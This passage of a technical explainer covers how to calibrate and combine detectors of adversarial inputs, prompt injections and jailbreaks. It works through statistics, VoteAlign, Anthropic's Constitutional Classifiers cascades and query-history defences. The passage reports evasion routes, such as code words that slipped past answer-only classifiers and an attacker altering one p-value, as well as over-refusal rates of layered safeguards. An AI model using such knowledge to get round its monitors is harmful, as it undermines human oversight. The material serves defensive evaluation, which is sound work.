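| 0.01% | 29,956 | 160,000 | 640,000 |

All these sizes grow in proportion to 1/*α* because the precision depends on how many benign inputs score above the threshold. Two hundred inputs at a 5% target and 10,000 at a 0.1% target both put about ten scores above the threshold, so both have a relative spread of about 30%. The correction from *n* to *n* + 1 matters much less. Berlin calculates that with 50,000 inputs and a 0.1% target, a correction of this kind moves the estimate by about 0.6%, while sampling error is about ±28%.

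The Neyman–Pearson bound applies to one threshold fixed in advance. An operator might want to control the false-positive rate at three thresholds, blocking inputs above one score, sending those above another to an analyst and logging those above a third. Bates and colleagues raise every conformal p-value enough that the guarantee holds at all thresholds simultaneously. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038.

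Calibration inputs from live traffic may include unrecognised attacks, which tend to score high and so push the threshold up. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that the ordinary Neyman–Pearson rule becomes too conservative when labels are wrong in this way, and offers an adjusted version that selects a lower calibration score as the threshold. Suppose 500 of 50,000 supposedly benign inputs are attacks, and the detector scores every attack above every benign input. At a 0.1% target, the ordinary rule allows only 38 scores above the threshold, and all 38 would belong to attacks. The detector would then catch only about 8% of attacks, even though it could separate them perfectly from benign inputs. The FPR would be zero, so checking false alarms would not reveal the problem.

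### Reporting a measured rate

The operator should also measure the FPR on benign inputs not used to set the threshold, and calculate an upper confidence bound for it. For example, if the detector raises no alarms on 1,000 benign inputs, its true FPR could still be about 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 3,000 false alarms per million benign inputs. This bound comes from the probability that a detector with a true FPR of *p* raises no alarms, (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is 0.30%.

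If there were one or more alarms, the upper bound is the FPR at which that number or fewer would occur 5% of the time. This is the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, bound. For a two-sided 95% interval, the operator uses 2.5% at each end. The usual normal approximation is unreliable here because the number of alarms is small.

Liang and colleagues found nine false alarms in about 1,000 digit images, which gives a confidence interval for the false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.41% to 1.70%. On a service where one input in a thousand is an attack, their detector's precision could therefore be between 5.5% and 19%. For SAEgis, even a test with no false alarms in 100 clean images would have been consistent with an FPR as high as 3.0%, so it could not have confirmed the 2% target.

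Larger tests narrow the confidence interval for the false-positive rate (FPR), but slowly. Berlin set a threshold for a 0.01% target on a public set of credit-card transactions and counted 13 alarms in 139,315 legitimate transactions. The measured rate of 0.0093% is about 7% below the target, but the confidence interval runs from 0.0050% to 0.0160%. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) uses the Neyman–Pearson rule with a 0.1% target and reports 27 alarms in 100,000 normal images, with a one-sided upper bound of 0.0372% on the FPR. To show at 95% confidence that an FPR is below 0.01%, an evaluator needs 29,956 benign inputs with no alarms, or about 47,400 with one alarm.

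These bounds assume that the inputs are independent. A thousand prompts from ten users contain less information than one prompt from each of a thousand users, because one person's habits can trigger the same false alarm many times. The evaluator must also choose the threshold before looking at the test results, because trying several thresholds on the test set and reporting the best one turns the test set into a second calibration set.

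### Why a false-positive rate is easier to calibrate than a probability

None of these thresholds gives the probability that a flagged input is an attack. Methods of probability calibration try to supply it, using labelled examples of both attacks and benign inputs. Platt scaling converts a score *s* into

probability of attack = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*))

and chooses *a* and *b* to fit the labels as well as possible. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that divides the model's raw outputs by one number, the temperature, and has no *b*. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that it was often the most effective remedy for networks whose stated confidence did not match their accuracy.

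Such rescaling normally keeps the inputs in the same order, so it cannot improve a detector's TPR at a given FPR. In tests by Bista and colleagues, temperature scaling gave exactly the same FPR and TPR as the tuned threshold for both language models.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input with score *s* is an attack are

*π* / (1 − *π*) × (frequency of *s* among attacks) / (frequency of *s* among benign inputs)

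where *π* is the base rate. The FPR depends only on how often each score occurs among benign inputs. A probability also depends on the base rate and on how past attacks scored, and Cisco, which sells security software, warns that past attacks are not a stable sample of future ones.

If only the base rate changes, the logarithm of the odds shifts by the same amount for every input, so an operator who knows the new rate can correct for it by adjusting *b*. If attacks fall from half of all inputs to one in a thousand, the adjustment is −6.9. Temperature scaling has no *b*, so it can't be corrected this way. A new kind of attack is harder to correct for because it changes the frequencies, and adding a constant can't undo that.

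An average over all inputs can hide the resulting errors. A common measure of probability calibration groups inputs by score, compares the average predicted probability in each group with the actual share of attacks, and averages the differences. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) calculated this error for a version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on 60 attacks hidden in documents and 778 benign documents. The error was 0.062 over all inputs but 0.907 on the attacks alone, to which the filter gave an average probability of about 9% of being attacks. The overall error was low because attacks made up only 7% of the inputs.

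Calibrating scores to the FPR gives operators a scale that keeps its meaning when the detector changes. Security companies retrain their detectors often, and a retrained model may give different scores to the same inputs. A customer's threshold that used to block about one benign request in 1,000 could then block one in 200. Berlin, who works at Cisco, converts each new model's scores to a fixed scale on which 0.3 always corresponds to an FPR of 1%, 0.5 to 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%. The conversion is fitted using only benign scores. After fitting on 59,706 legitimate card transactions, the FPRs at those three scores were 1.023%, 0.1005% and 0.0093% on the other legitimate transactions.

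A calibrated FPR still leaves the precision unknown. An operator who can judge inputs in batches can bound the expected precision by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to conformal p-values. The procedure sorts the p-values of *m* inputs, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest is at most *qk*/*m*, and flags the *k* inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, on average, at most a fraction *q* of the flagged inputs are then false alarms, whatever the base rate.

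When attacks are rare, this method needs a large calibration set. In a batch of one million inputs, raising 1,000 alarms with *q* = 10% requires p-values of 0.0001 or less. No conformal p-value can be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), so the calibration set must contain at least 9,999 inputs. The guarantee is again an average over calibration sets, so with an unlucky set, the expected share of alarms that are false can exceed 10%.

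### The assumption behind the guarantees

Every guarantee here assumes that the calibration inputs and future benign inputs come from the same distribution. The Neyman–Pearson rule also requires them to be independent. The conformal p-value requires only exchangeability, meaning that all orderings of the calibration inputs and the new input are equally likely.

The detector must also be final before calibration starts. If developers study the false alarms in the calibration set and retrain the detector to avoid them, those inputs will score lower than new ones of the same kind, and the threshold will be too low. Bista and colleagues therefore recommend collecting a fresh set of legitimate inputs after every update.

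Even a fresh calibration set may not be representative. Emails confirmed as legitimate have usually passed an earlier filter, or an analyst or customer has cleared them. If the earlier filter blocked some harmless but suspicious-looking emails that nobody reviewed, the set lacks the inputs that would have raised the threshold.

If the benign distribution changes after calibration, the average FPR of a conformal threshold is at most *α* + *ε*, where *ε* is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of inputs. When the target is low, even a small shift can raise the FPR well above it. Suppose that 0.5% of new benign traffic is of a kind missing from the calibration set, and the detector flags all of it. An FPR of 0.1% would rise to about 0.6%. Larger shifts are easy to produce. A single-layer version of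 SAEgis flagged 41 of 100 clean medical images after calibration on everyday pictures. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore calibrate their detectors twice, on 200 curated prompts and on prompts from real users.

The target also applies only to benign inputs as a whole. If 1% of them come from security teachers, a detector that flags all of those and no other benign inputs still meets a 1% target. An operator who wants to protect such a group has to calibrate the threshold or measure the FPR on that group separately, which takes several hundred or several thousand benign inputs per group.

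## How can better scores and combined detectors reduce false alarms?

Suppose a detector gives an attack a score of 0.8 and an ordinary photograph a score of 0.9. Any threshold low enough to flag the attack also flags the photograph, and a threshold between the two scores flags only the photograph. Separating them correctly requires a score that ranks the attack above the photograph, or a second source of evidence.

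A detector with a high AUROC still scores some benign inputs above some attacks. With a target FPR of 0.1%, the threshold must exceed 99.9% of benign scores, so the detector misses an attack that outscores only 99.8% of them. Wan and Yang therefore argue that better average separation between attacks and benign inputs does not necessarily improve detection at a low FPR.

### Feature Squeezing

Feature Squeezing, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2017, scores an image by how much the model's predictions change when the image is simplified, or "squeezed." The classifier gives each class a probability for the original image and another for the squeezed copy. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities, and is at most 2. If the classifier gives the original a 90% chance of being a cat and 10% of being a dog, and the copy 20% and 80%, the score is 0.7 + 0.7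 = 1.4.

Different squeezers undo different attacks. Reducing a picture of a digit to pure black and white erases small changes spread over all the pixels, but it caught only about 56% of the Carlini–Wagner attacks that change a few pixels heavily, because heavy changes survive the rounding. Replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours removes isolated changes, and it caught 82% to 94% of the same attacks.

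An operator rarely knows which attack to expect, so Xu and colleagues take the largest score that any squeezer produces. At a target false positive rate of 5%, the combined detector caught 98.2% of successful attacks on digits, compared with 90.3% for the best single squeezer.

Taking the largest score also raises the scores of legitimate images, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, because each image is scored by the squeezer that damages it most. The threshold has to rise to compensate. On ImageNet photographs, a squeezer that only reduces colour depth needed a threshold of 0.35, while its combination with two smoothing filters needed 1.21. At that threshold, the combination missed 57% of the successful attacks made with Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step method, and lowering the threshold would have raised an FPR that already exceeded the 5% target.

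A 5% false-positive target is also far too high for a service that receives few attacks. When Wan and Yang calibrated Feature Squeezing to a 0.1% target on a newer image model, the detector caught 21.5% of the attacks in their main test.

### VoteAlign

Wan and Yang's detector, VoteAlign, is designed to improve the ranking where the threshold will fall. It protects CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as class names. CLIP processes the image in 12 successive blocks. VoteAlign uses the 768 numbers that CLIP already computes to summarise the image after blocks 4, 8 and 12.

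Three small models, called heads, each turn these numbers into a score. One is a neural network that uses the numbers from all three blocks, another is a weighted sum of the same numbers, and the last is a neural network that uses only the numbers from block 12. Each head is trained separately on 8,000 pairs of images, each a clean image and its attacked version, and on other benign images.

All three heads learn to tell attacks from benign images. The weighted sum and the block-12 network also train against the hardest benign images. Before each pass through the training data, the program finds the 1% of benign images that the head currently scores highest. For each such image with score *b*, and each attack with score *a*, the head then incurs a penalty of

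log(1 + e^(1 + *b* − *a*))

The penalty is close to zero when the attack scores far above the benign image, and it grows steadily once the benign image scores higher than the attack. The block-12 network receives a similar penalty if an attacked image does not score higher than its own clean original.

The heads produce scores on different scales, so a plain average would give the most weight to the head with the largest numbers. VoteAlign subtracts a reference value for benign images from each score and divides by the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of benign scores. It then averages the three results with equal weight. Wan and Yang set the threshold for this average on 50,000 benign images, using the Neyman–Pearson rule with a target false-positive rate of 0.1%.

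VoteAlign raises an alarm only if an image's average exceeds the threshold and a linear support vector machine (SVM) also classifies the image as an attack. The SVM uses all 2,304 numbers from the three blocks to separate attacks from benign images with a flat boundary, which stays fixed during calibration. Two images with the same average can differ in these numbers, so the SVM can confirm one and reject the other. Because the SVM can only remove alarms, the guarantee on the average's false-positive rate also covers the final decision.

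Wan and Yang tested the detector on 100,000 other benign photographs from ImageNet and on 3,066 successful attacks. The attacks used projected gradient descent, which repeats small steps like those of Goodfellow and colleagues. In this test, every pixel value stayed within 3/255 of the original. The best existing detector in the comparison was *TTP* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025), which compares CLIP's internal summary of an image before and after adding padding around it. Padding changes the summary of an attacked image much more than that of a clean one. All the detectors used the same calibration images and target. The last column gives the precision these rates would produce on a service where one input in a thousand is an attack.

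| Detector | False alarms in 100,000 | TPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoteAlign | 27 | 99.97% | 79% |
| TTP | 89 | 95.56% | 52% |
| Feature Squeezing | 79 | 21.46% | 21% |

VoteAlign missed one attack, while TTP missed 136. On the hardest of five attack methods, VoteAlign detected 99.5% of attacks and TTP detected 59.1%.

The comparison favours VoteAlign somewhat, because its heads were trained on attacks made with the same method as those in the main test, while TTP needs no attack examples. The amount of training data explains little of the gap, though, since VoteAlign missed about ten attacks on average with only 256 training pairs. The test images had also appeared in earlier reports, so they were not entirely new.

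A more serious limitation is that all five methods targeted only the classifier. The TPR therefore measures how often VoteAlign detects attackers who don't know about it or don't try to evade it. The false-alarm count comes from ImageNet photographs and may differ for other kinds of image.

### What the second classifier contributed

Wan and Yang retrained the whole detector ten times on resampled data to measure how much the heads and the SVM each contributed. The averages below combine their reported counts with their percentage reductions.

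| Rule | False alarms in 100,000 | Missed attacks out of 3,066 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the heads only | about 77 | 1.6 |
| SVM only | 48 | about 0.5 |
| Both must flag the image | about 29 | 1.8 |

The average of the heads alone misses far fewer attacks than TTP, so the better score accounts for nearly all of the gain in detection. But it raises almost as many false alarms as TTP. Requiring the SVM to confirm each alarm removes 62% of these false alarms and adds only 0.2 missed attacks per version.

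A stricter threshold would also have removed false alarms, so a fairer test holds their number fixed. Wan and Yang allowed each rule up to 30 false alarms and chose its best threshold after seeing the results. The average then missed 3.0 attacks, the joint rule 1.7 and the SVM alone 0.9, so adding the heads to the SVM made it slightly worse at this operating point. Across FPRs up to 0.1%, the joint rule had the highest mean TPR, at 99.66%, compared with 99.59% for the average and 99.46% for the SVM. These differences are tiny, so they give little reason to choose the more complicated detector over a well-calibrated SVM.

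The heads also make different errors. With the SVM check, the block-12 network raised eight false alarms but missed about 40 attacks. Averaging all three heads reduced the misses to about one, with 27 false alarms.

### Agreement and any-alarm rules

VoteAlign's final step is an agreement rule, which flags an input only if both detectors do. Its FPR cannot exceed that of the stricter detector. An any-alarm rule flags an input if at least one detector does. If the two detectors have false-positive rates *a* and *b*, then

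FPR of the any-alarm rule = *a* + *b* − FPR of the agreement rule

An any-alarm rule, which flags an input when either of two detectors does, has a false-positive rate at least as high as the larger of their individual rates and at most as high as their sum. It also catches at least as many attacks as the stronger detector, while a rule that requires both detectors to agree catches at most as many as the weaker one.

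Within these limits, everything depends on how often the detectors err on the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula for attacks that get past two safeguards, and it works equally well for false alarms. If *ρ* is the correlation between the two detectors' alarms on benign inputs, then

FPR of the agreement rule = *ab* + *ρ*√[*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)]

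For two detectors that each have an FPR of 1%, the formula gives:

| Correlation | Both flag the input | At least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.89% |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 1.50% |
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00% |

Multiplying the two rates, which gives 0.01%, is correct only in the first row. A correlation of 0.1 makes shared false alarms about 11 times as common. In VoteAlign, the average and the SVM had false-alarm rates of 77 and 48 in 100,000. If their errors were independent, they would share 0.04 false alarms per 100,000. They actually shared about 29, roughly 800 times as many, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48. Both tests use the same internal numbers and were trained on similar attacks, so a photograph that misleads one will often mislead the other.

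Adding more votes doesn't help much if the voters make the same mistakes. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) describes a prompt-injection detector that takes a vote among the layers of a language model, and derives a bound on its FPR that shrinks exponentially as layers are added. Suppose each layer errs on 10% of benign inputs and an alarm needs at least half of the votes. If the layers err independently, a standard bound of this type limits the FPR to 0.004% with 32 layers. But the layers of a network build on one another, so their errors may not be independent. If the same 10% of inputs mislead every layer, the FPR stays at 10% however many layers vote. It could reach 20% if the errors are spread over 20% of inputs, with exactly half of the layers wrong on each.

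Detectors that work in different ways can share far fewer false alarms. In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran five text detectors on 2,707 benign texts of the kind an AI agent might meet on the web. Their published rates imply 46 false alarms when a text is flagged if any detector flags it. That equals the sum of the detectors' separate counts, so no text triggered two of them. This doesn't prove that the detectors err independently, because at such low rates overlap would be rare whether their errors were independent or tended to fall on different texts.

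The any-alarm rule still caught only slightly more attacks than the best single detector (30.8% compared with 27.7%), and it raised the FPR from 0.11% to 1.70%. If one text in a thousand were an attack, switching from the single detector to the any-alarm rule would reduce precision from 20% to about 2%. One of the five detectors caught no attacks and contributed only false alarms. A majority vote removed all 46 false alarms but reduced the TPR to 5.9%.

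These rules also assume that every detector judges the same input, but the layered filters around a language model often don't. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around the model Vicuna-7B on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. They counted every unanswered prompt as a false refusal, including the 8% that the unprotected model refused. With one safeguard at a time, 8% to 39% of the prompts went unanswered.

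When the safeguards were tested separately, at least one led to a refusal for 60% of the prompts. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 81%, so the errors overlapped considerably. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all seven safeguards together, the system refused 83% of the prompts, including 23 that it had answered under every safeguard separately. One safeguard adds instructions to the model's system prompt, and another replaces the user's prompt with several slightly scrambled copies and takes a vote on the responses. Both affect later steps in the system, so combining the separately measured errors underestimated the total.

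Some of the layers also added little protection. On 800 attack prompts from searches that took the defences into account, four of the seven safeguards each let the model's own response through unchanged at least 770 times, while a classifier of prompts and responses blocked 786 of the prompts.

An operator can avoid guessing about correlations by calibrating the final rule as a single detector. Feature Squeezing does this in effect by setting its threshold from the largest squeezer scores, since the largest score exceeds the threshold whenever any squeezer's score does. The operator can also divide the target FPR among the detectors. Five detectors with a true FPR of at most 0.02% each cannot exceed 0.1% together, however much their false positives overlap. But a smaller target needs more calibration data. The Neyman–Pearson minimum for 0.02% is about 15,000 benign inputs, five times as many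 as for 0.1%.

Combining the scores before setting a threshold can catch attacks that shift several scores slightly, but it can also hide large shifts. In *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) consider two scores that vary independently around zero on normal inputs. If an unusual input raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount, their sum does not change. Even if each score shifts by three standard deviations, a threshold on the sum with an FPR of 5% would catch only 5% of such inputs.

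Magesh and colleagues instead compute a p-value for each score. For two scores and a 5% target, the simplest version of their rule flags an input if the smaller p-value is at most 2.5% or both are at most 5%. In the same example, it would catch 85%. When both scores rise by three standard deviations, the sum catches slightly more than the rule, 99.5% against 98%. Separate tests are therefore the safer choice when the operator doesn't know how an attack will affect the scores. The full method adjusts the cut-offs so that its false-alarm guarantee holds however the scores depend on each other.

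### The false discovery rate

A rule can also combine evidence across inputs. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the share of errors among a study's findings, such as the effects of a drug on many outcomes. For a detector, the false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms in a batch, with a batch without alarms counted as zero.

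The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure compares each p-value with a limit that depends on its rank. For a batch of ten inputs and a target FDR of *q* = 10%, the limit for the *k*-th smallest p-value is *kq*/10, or *k* × 0.01.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes | flag |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | yes | flag |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.03 | yes | flag |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | no | flag |
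| 5 | 0.048 | 0.05 | yes | flag |
| 6 | 0.210 | 0.06 | no | pass |
| 7 | 0.380 | 0.07 | no | pass |
| 8 | 0.550 | 0.08 | no | pass |
| 9 | 0.740 | 0.09 | no | pass |
| 10 | 0.920 | 0.10 | no | pass |

The largest rank whose p-value is within its limit is 5, so the procedure flags the five inputs with the smallest p-values. That includes the fourth, even though its p-value of 0.045 is above the limit for its rank.

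The procedure chooses the cut-off that gives the most alarms while keeping the estimated share of false ones at or below *q*. A benign input has at most a 4.8% chance of a p-value of 0.048 or less, so ten benign inputs would produce at most 0.48 such p-values on average. Flagging everything up to 0.048 gives five alarms, so the estimated share is 0.48 / 5, or 9.6%, just under the target. Stopping at 0.045 would give four alarms and an estimate of 0.45 / 4, or 11.3%.

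A fixed per-input FPR of 5% would have flagged the same five inputs, but the two rules can differ when the rest of the batch changes. Suppose the first four inputs had p-values above 0.5 instead. The input at 0.048 would then rank first and face a limit of 0.01, so Benjamini–Hochberg would not flag it, while the fixed rule still would. In a batch of 1,000 benign inputs, the fixed rule raises about 50 false alarms. With *q* = 10%, Benjamini–Hochberg raises none in at least 90% of such batches.

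But a low FDR does not guarantee high precision over time. Suppose an operator applies the procedure to batches of ten on a service where one input in a thousand is an attack. Among 1,000 batches, about 990 contain no attack, and with *q* = 10% about 99 of those raise a false alarm. The remaining batches contain only about ten attacks in total, so more than 90% of all alarms would be false. The FDR would still meet its target because it is an average across batches, and the many batches with no alarms count as zero. The problem largely disappears when batches are big enough to contain many detectable attacks.

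Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests. Conformal p-values from one calibration set are not independent, because an unusual set affects all of them. The proof by Bates and colleagues covers this dependence, but other methods fail under it. One is Fisher's test, which pools the p-values of a batch to decide whether it contains any outliers. Its false-alarm rate rises from the intended 5% to 20.5% when the calibration set is large and the batch is three times as large, even though the correlation between any two p-values is tiny.

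Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025) show in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* that an attacker can sometimes break the procedure's false discovery rate guarantee by changing just one p-value.

Bates and colleagues recommend controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) when each alarm leads to substantial manual work, such as reviewing a suspicious payment and calling the customer. The procedure needs the whole batch before it can flag any input, so it suits a review queue better than a filter that must answer immediately.

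## When should an alarm lead to a second check instead of a block?

A second check is worthwhile if it judges suspicious inputs more accurately than the first detector and is practical to run on all of them. The first detector can then use a low threshold, because most of its false alarms will only use some computing time or cause a short delay.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

A two-stage cascade runs a fast, sensitive detector on every input, then passes flagged inputs to a slower, more accurate one, a step called escalation. In the simplest version, the system blocks an input only if both detectors flag it.

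The service receives 1,000,000 inputs a day, and 1,000 of them are attacks. Suppose the first detector catches 96% of attacks at an FPR of 5%. Of the inputs that reach it, the second detector flags 93.75% of the attacks and 1% of the benign ones.

| | Attacks | Benign inputs | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Escalated | 960 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Blocked | 900 | about 500 | 64% |

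The combined TPR is 0.96 × 0.9375, or 90%, and the combined FPR is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%. A single detector with the same TPR and an FPR of 1% had a precision of only 8.3%. The first stage helps by raising the base rate at the second stage from 0.1% to 1.9%.

If the first detector uses *c*₁ units of compute per input, the second uses *c*₂, and the first escalates a share *e* of inputs to the second, the average compute per input is *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂. With one million inputs a day, *c*₁ = 1, *c*₂ = 20, and about 5% of inputs escalated, the two detectors together use about 2 million units a day. Running the second detector on every input would use 20 million.

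A person can rarely do the second check at this volume. The slower group in Layman and Roden's experiment averaged 21.4 seconds per alarm. At that rate, checking 50,910 escalated inputs a day would take about 300 hours, and checking only the 1,400 that both detectors flag would take about eight.

The 1% figure in this example applies to benign inputs that already look suspicious, and a detector may do much worse on those than on ordinary traffic. Suppose the second detector would flag 1% of all benign inputs, or 9,990 a day. If all of these were among the 49,950 that the first detector escalates, the combined FPR would still be 1%, and the cascade would save money but raise as many false alarms as running the second detector on every input. An operator therefore has to measure the second detector on escalated inputs. The second detector also can't recover the 40 attacks that the first one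 missed, so the first threshold has to be low enough to catch nearly all attacks.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for the filters that stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first generation had no cascade, meaning that an alarm did not lead to a second check. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one classifier that checks the user's prompt and another that checks the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model wrote to fit a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list includes permitted kinds, such as explaining the properties of household chemicals, to limit false positives.

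The main results come from two versions of the safeguard. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack one of them, a prototype, and an estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to extract answers to ten dangerous questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for it to be deployed.

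A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, refused 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, a rise of 0.38 percentage points that Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. It also required 23.7% more computation. It blocked 95% of jailbreaks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone, but it did not go through the same human testing. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved training to the prototype's broader rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%, so the breadth of a filter's rules can matter as much as how well the filter works.

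In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system in three steps. Attackers had learned to make the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, which looked harmless to a classifier that checked only the answer. The first step was an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt. It used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers.

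The second step was a cascade. Its first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second stage and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The first stage therefore accounted for (1/3) / (1/3 + 0.10), or 77%, of the total compute, so further savings had to come from there.

In the third step, a linear probe replaced the first stage. It reuses numbers Claude has already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Average computation falls from 0.433 to 0.055 of that needed for a second-stage check, which accounts for the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

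The probe's score also counts toward the final decision. For an escalated exchange, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's raw score to 0.45 times the classifier's and compares the sum with a threshold. A very high probe score can therefore outweigh a low classifier score, which could not happen if the system required both to flag the exchange.

The probe produces a new score after every token (a word or part of a word), and one high score could cut off a harmless answer. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, and it keeps a running average when in use. Training also gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful. In a harmless text, those tokens are the likely false alarms, so training penalized them heavily.

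The table compares Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the older design with the three new designs. A jailbreak is high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attack queries | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
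| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and clear, but the reduction in refusals depends on the comparison. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. However, the 0.38% is the increase in refused conversations under rules about chemical weapons, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries refused under broader rules. Compared with the older design in the table, refusals fell by 32%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The probe may be partly responsible for the final system's higher refusal rate, since it flagged more benign scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

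The evidence that the final system is harder to break is also weaker than the rates suggest. With one jailbreak found in 198,000 queries, the true rate could be as high as 0.028 per thousand at 95% confidence, which is above the 0.019 measured for the oldest design. No tester found a universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade without the probe.

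The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a December 2025 shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on it. The rate counts every flagged query, harmful or not, so it puts an upper limit on the FPR but leaves the precision unknown. The same is true of the 0.03% estimate for Fable 5.

### Deferring uncertain cases

A system with deferral can allow an input, block it, or send it to a person or a stronger model. The expected-loss rule for blocking extends to this case. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed attack 100 and a review 0.5, and the reviewer is always right. For an input with probability *p* of being an attack, the average loss is 100*p* for allowing it, 1 − *p* for blocking it and 0.5 for reviewing it. The policy with the lowest average loss is to allow inputs when *p* is below 0.5%, review them when it is between 0.5% and 50%, and block the rest.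 Without a reviewer, the cut-off for blocking would be about 1%.

In October 2026, Lan and colleagues tested deferral for prompt injection, using these same costs as an illustration. They tried three detectors, one at a time, for the first decision: the two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, and Jev, a commercial model trained to give probabilities that software can act on. The language model GPT-5.5 reviewed the deferred inputs. The team fixed all prompts, thresholds and calibration settings on separate data before running the 47,611 test inputs.

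None of the models could have blocked attacks reliably at a low false-positive rate. At a rate of 1%, Jev caught 12.5% of attacks, GPT-5.5 caught 8.4%, the larger Prompt Guard caught 1.2%, and the smaller one caught 0.9%. Sending 91.9% of inputs to GPT-5.5 for a second check cut the larger Prompt Guard's misses from 93.2% of attacks to 1%, but it also raised false positives from 10% to 40.6% of benign inputs and the average wait from 0.04 to 3.7 seconds.

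The reviewer was a large part of the problem. Lan and colleagues chose its threshold to avoid misses, and on the calibration data it missed no attacks but flagged 98.6% of benign inputs. Under the costs above, consulting a reviewer with those error rates would always cost more than blocking at once, because the review adds 0.5 and the operator would still block almost every benign input.

The overall costs are hard to apply elsewhere because attacks made up 88.2% of the test inputs. The three systems cost between 1.35 and 1.39 per input at the point where misses fell below 1%. Blocking every input would have cost 0.12, because so few were benign. On a service where one input in a thousand is an attack, allowing everything would cost 0.1 per input, while false alarms alone would cost about 0.4 at an FPR of 40.6%. Deferral would therefore have been a poor choice in both settings, although everyday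 traffic might produce fewer false alarms than these test inputs, some of which were deliberately difficult.

The 91.9% escalation rate does not apply to ordinary traffic either, but the counts set a lower limit on the share of benign inputs escalated. The system escalated about 43,750 inputs, and the test contained only 41,981 attacks, so at least 1,769 of the 5,630 benign inputs, or 31%, were escalated. That is far more than the 5.5% of traffic that Anthropic's probe escalates. Also, 86% of the attacks came from BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in outside material, and a different mixture could change the TPRs considerably.

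### Comparing a query with earlier ones

A reviewer who looks at the same input again may repeat the first detector's mistake. Earlier queries offer evidence that the input alone does not, such as the near-duplicates that a trial-and-error attack produces. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) looks for this pattern and ignores how unusual each image is. A smudged digit or a badly lit photograph therefore causes no alarm unless a very similar image came before it.

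Blacklight first rounds pixel values to coarse steps, so that tiny changes disappear. It then slides a window of 20 values along the image and converts each window into a hash, a code that changes completely if any value in the window changes. A small colour image from CIFAR-10 yields 3,053 hashes, of which Blacklight keeps the top 50 in numerical order as the image's fingerprint. It flags a query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with that of any earlier query.

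In tests on four image collections, this threshold gave a false positive rate below 0.1%. Blacklight detected every attack by five methods, usually after two to seven queries, though the method that took longest to detect required up to 48 on average. Without the defence, the attacks typically needed hundreds to tens of thousands of queries to succeed.

Waiting for several alarms can reduce false positives further. Suppose a detector flags each benign query with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. A client who sends 100 benign queries has a 63% chance of causing at least one alarm but only a 0.05% chance of causing six or more. An attacker whose queries trigger alarms 90% of the time would reach six after about seven queries on average. The calculation doesn't hold for a client whose queries resemble one another, because whatever causes the first false alarm will probably cause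 the next.

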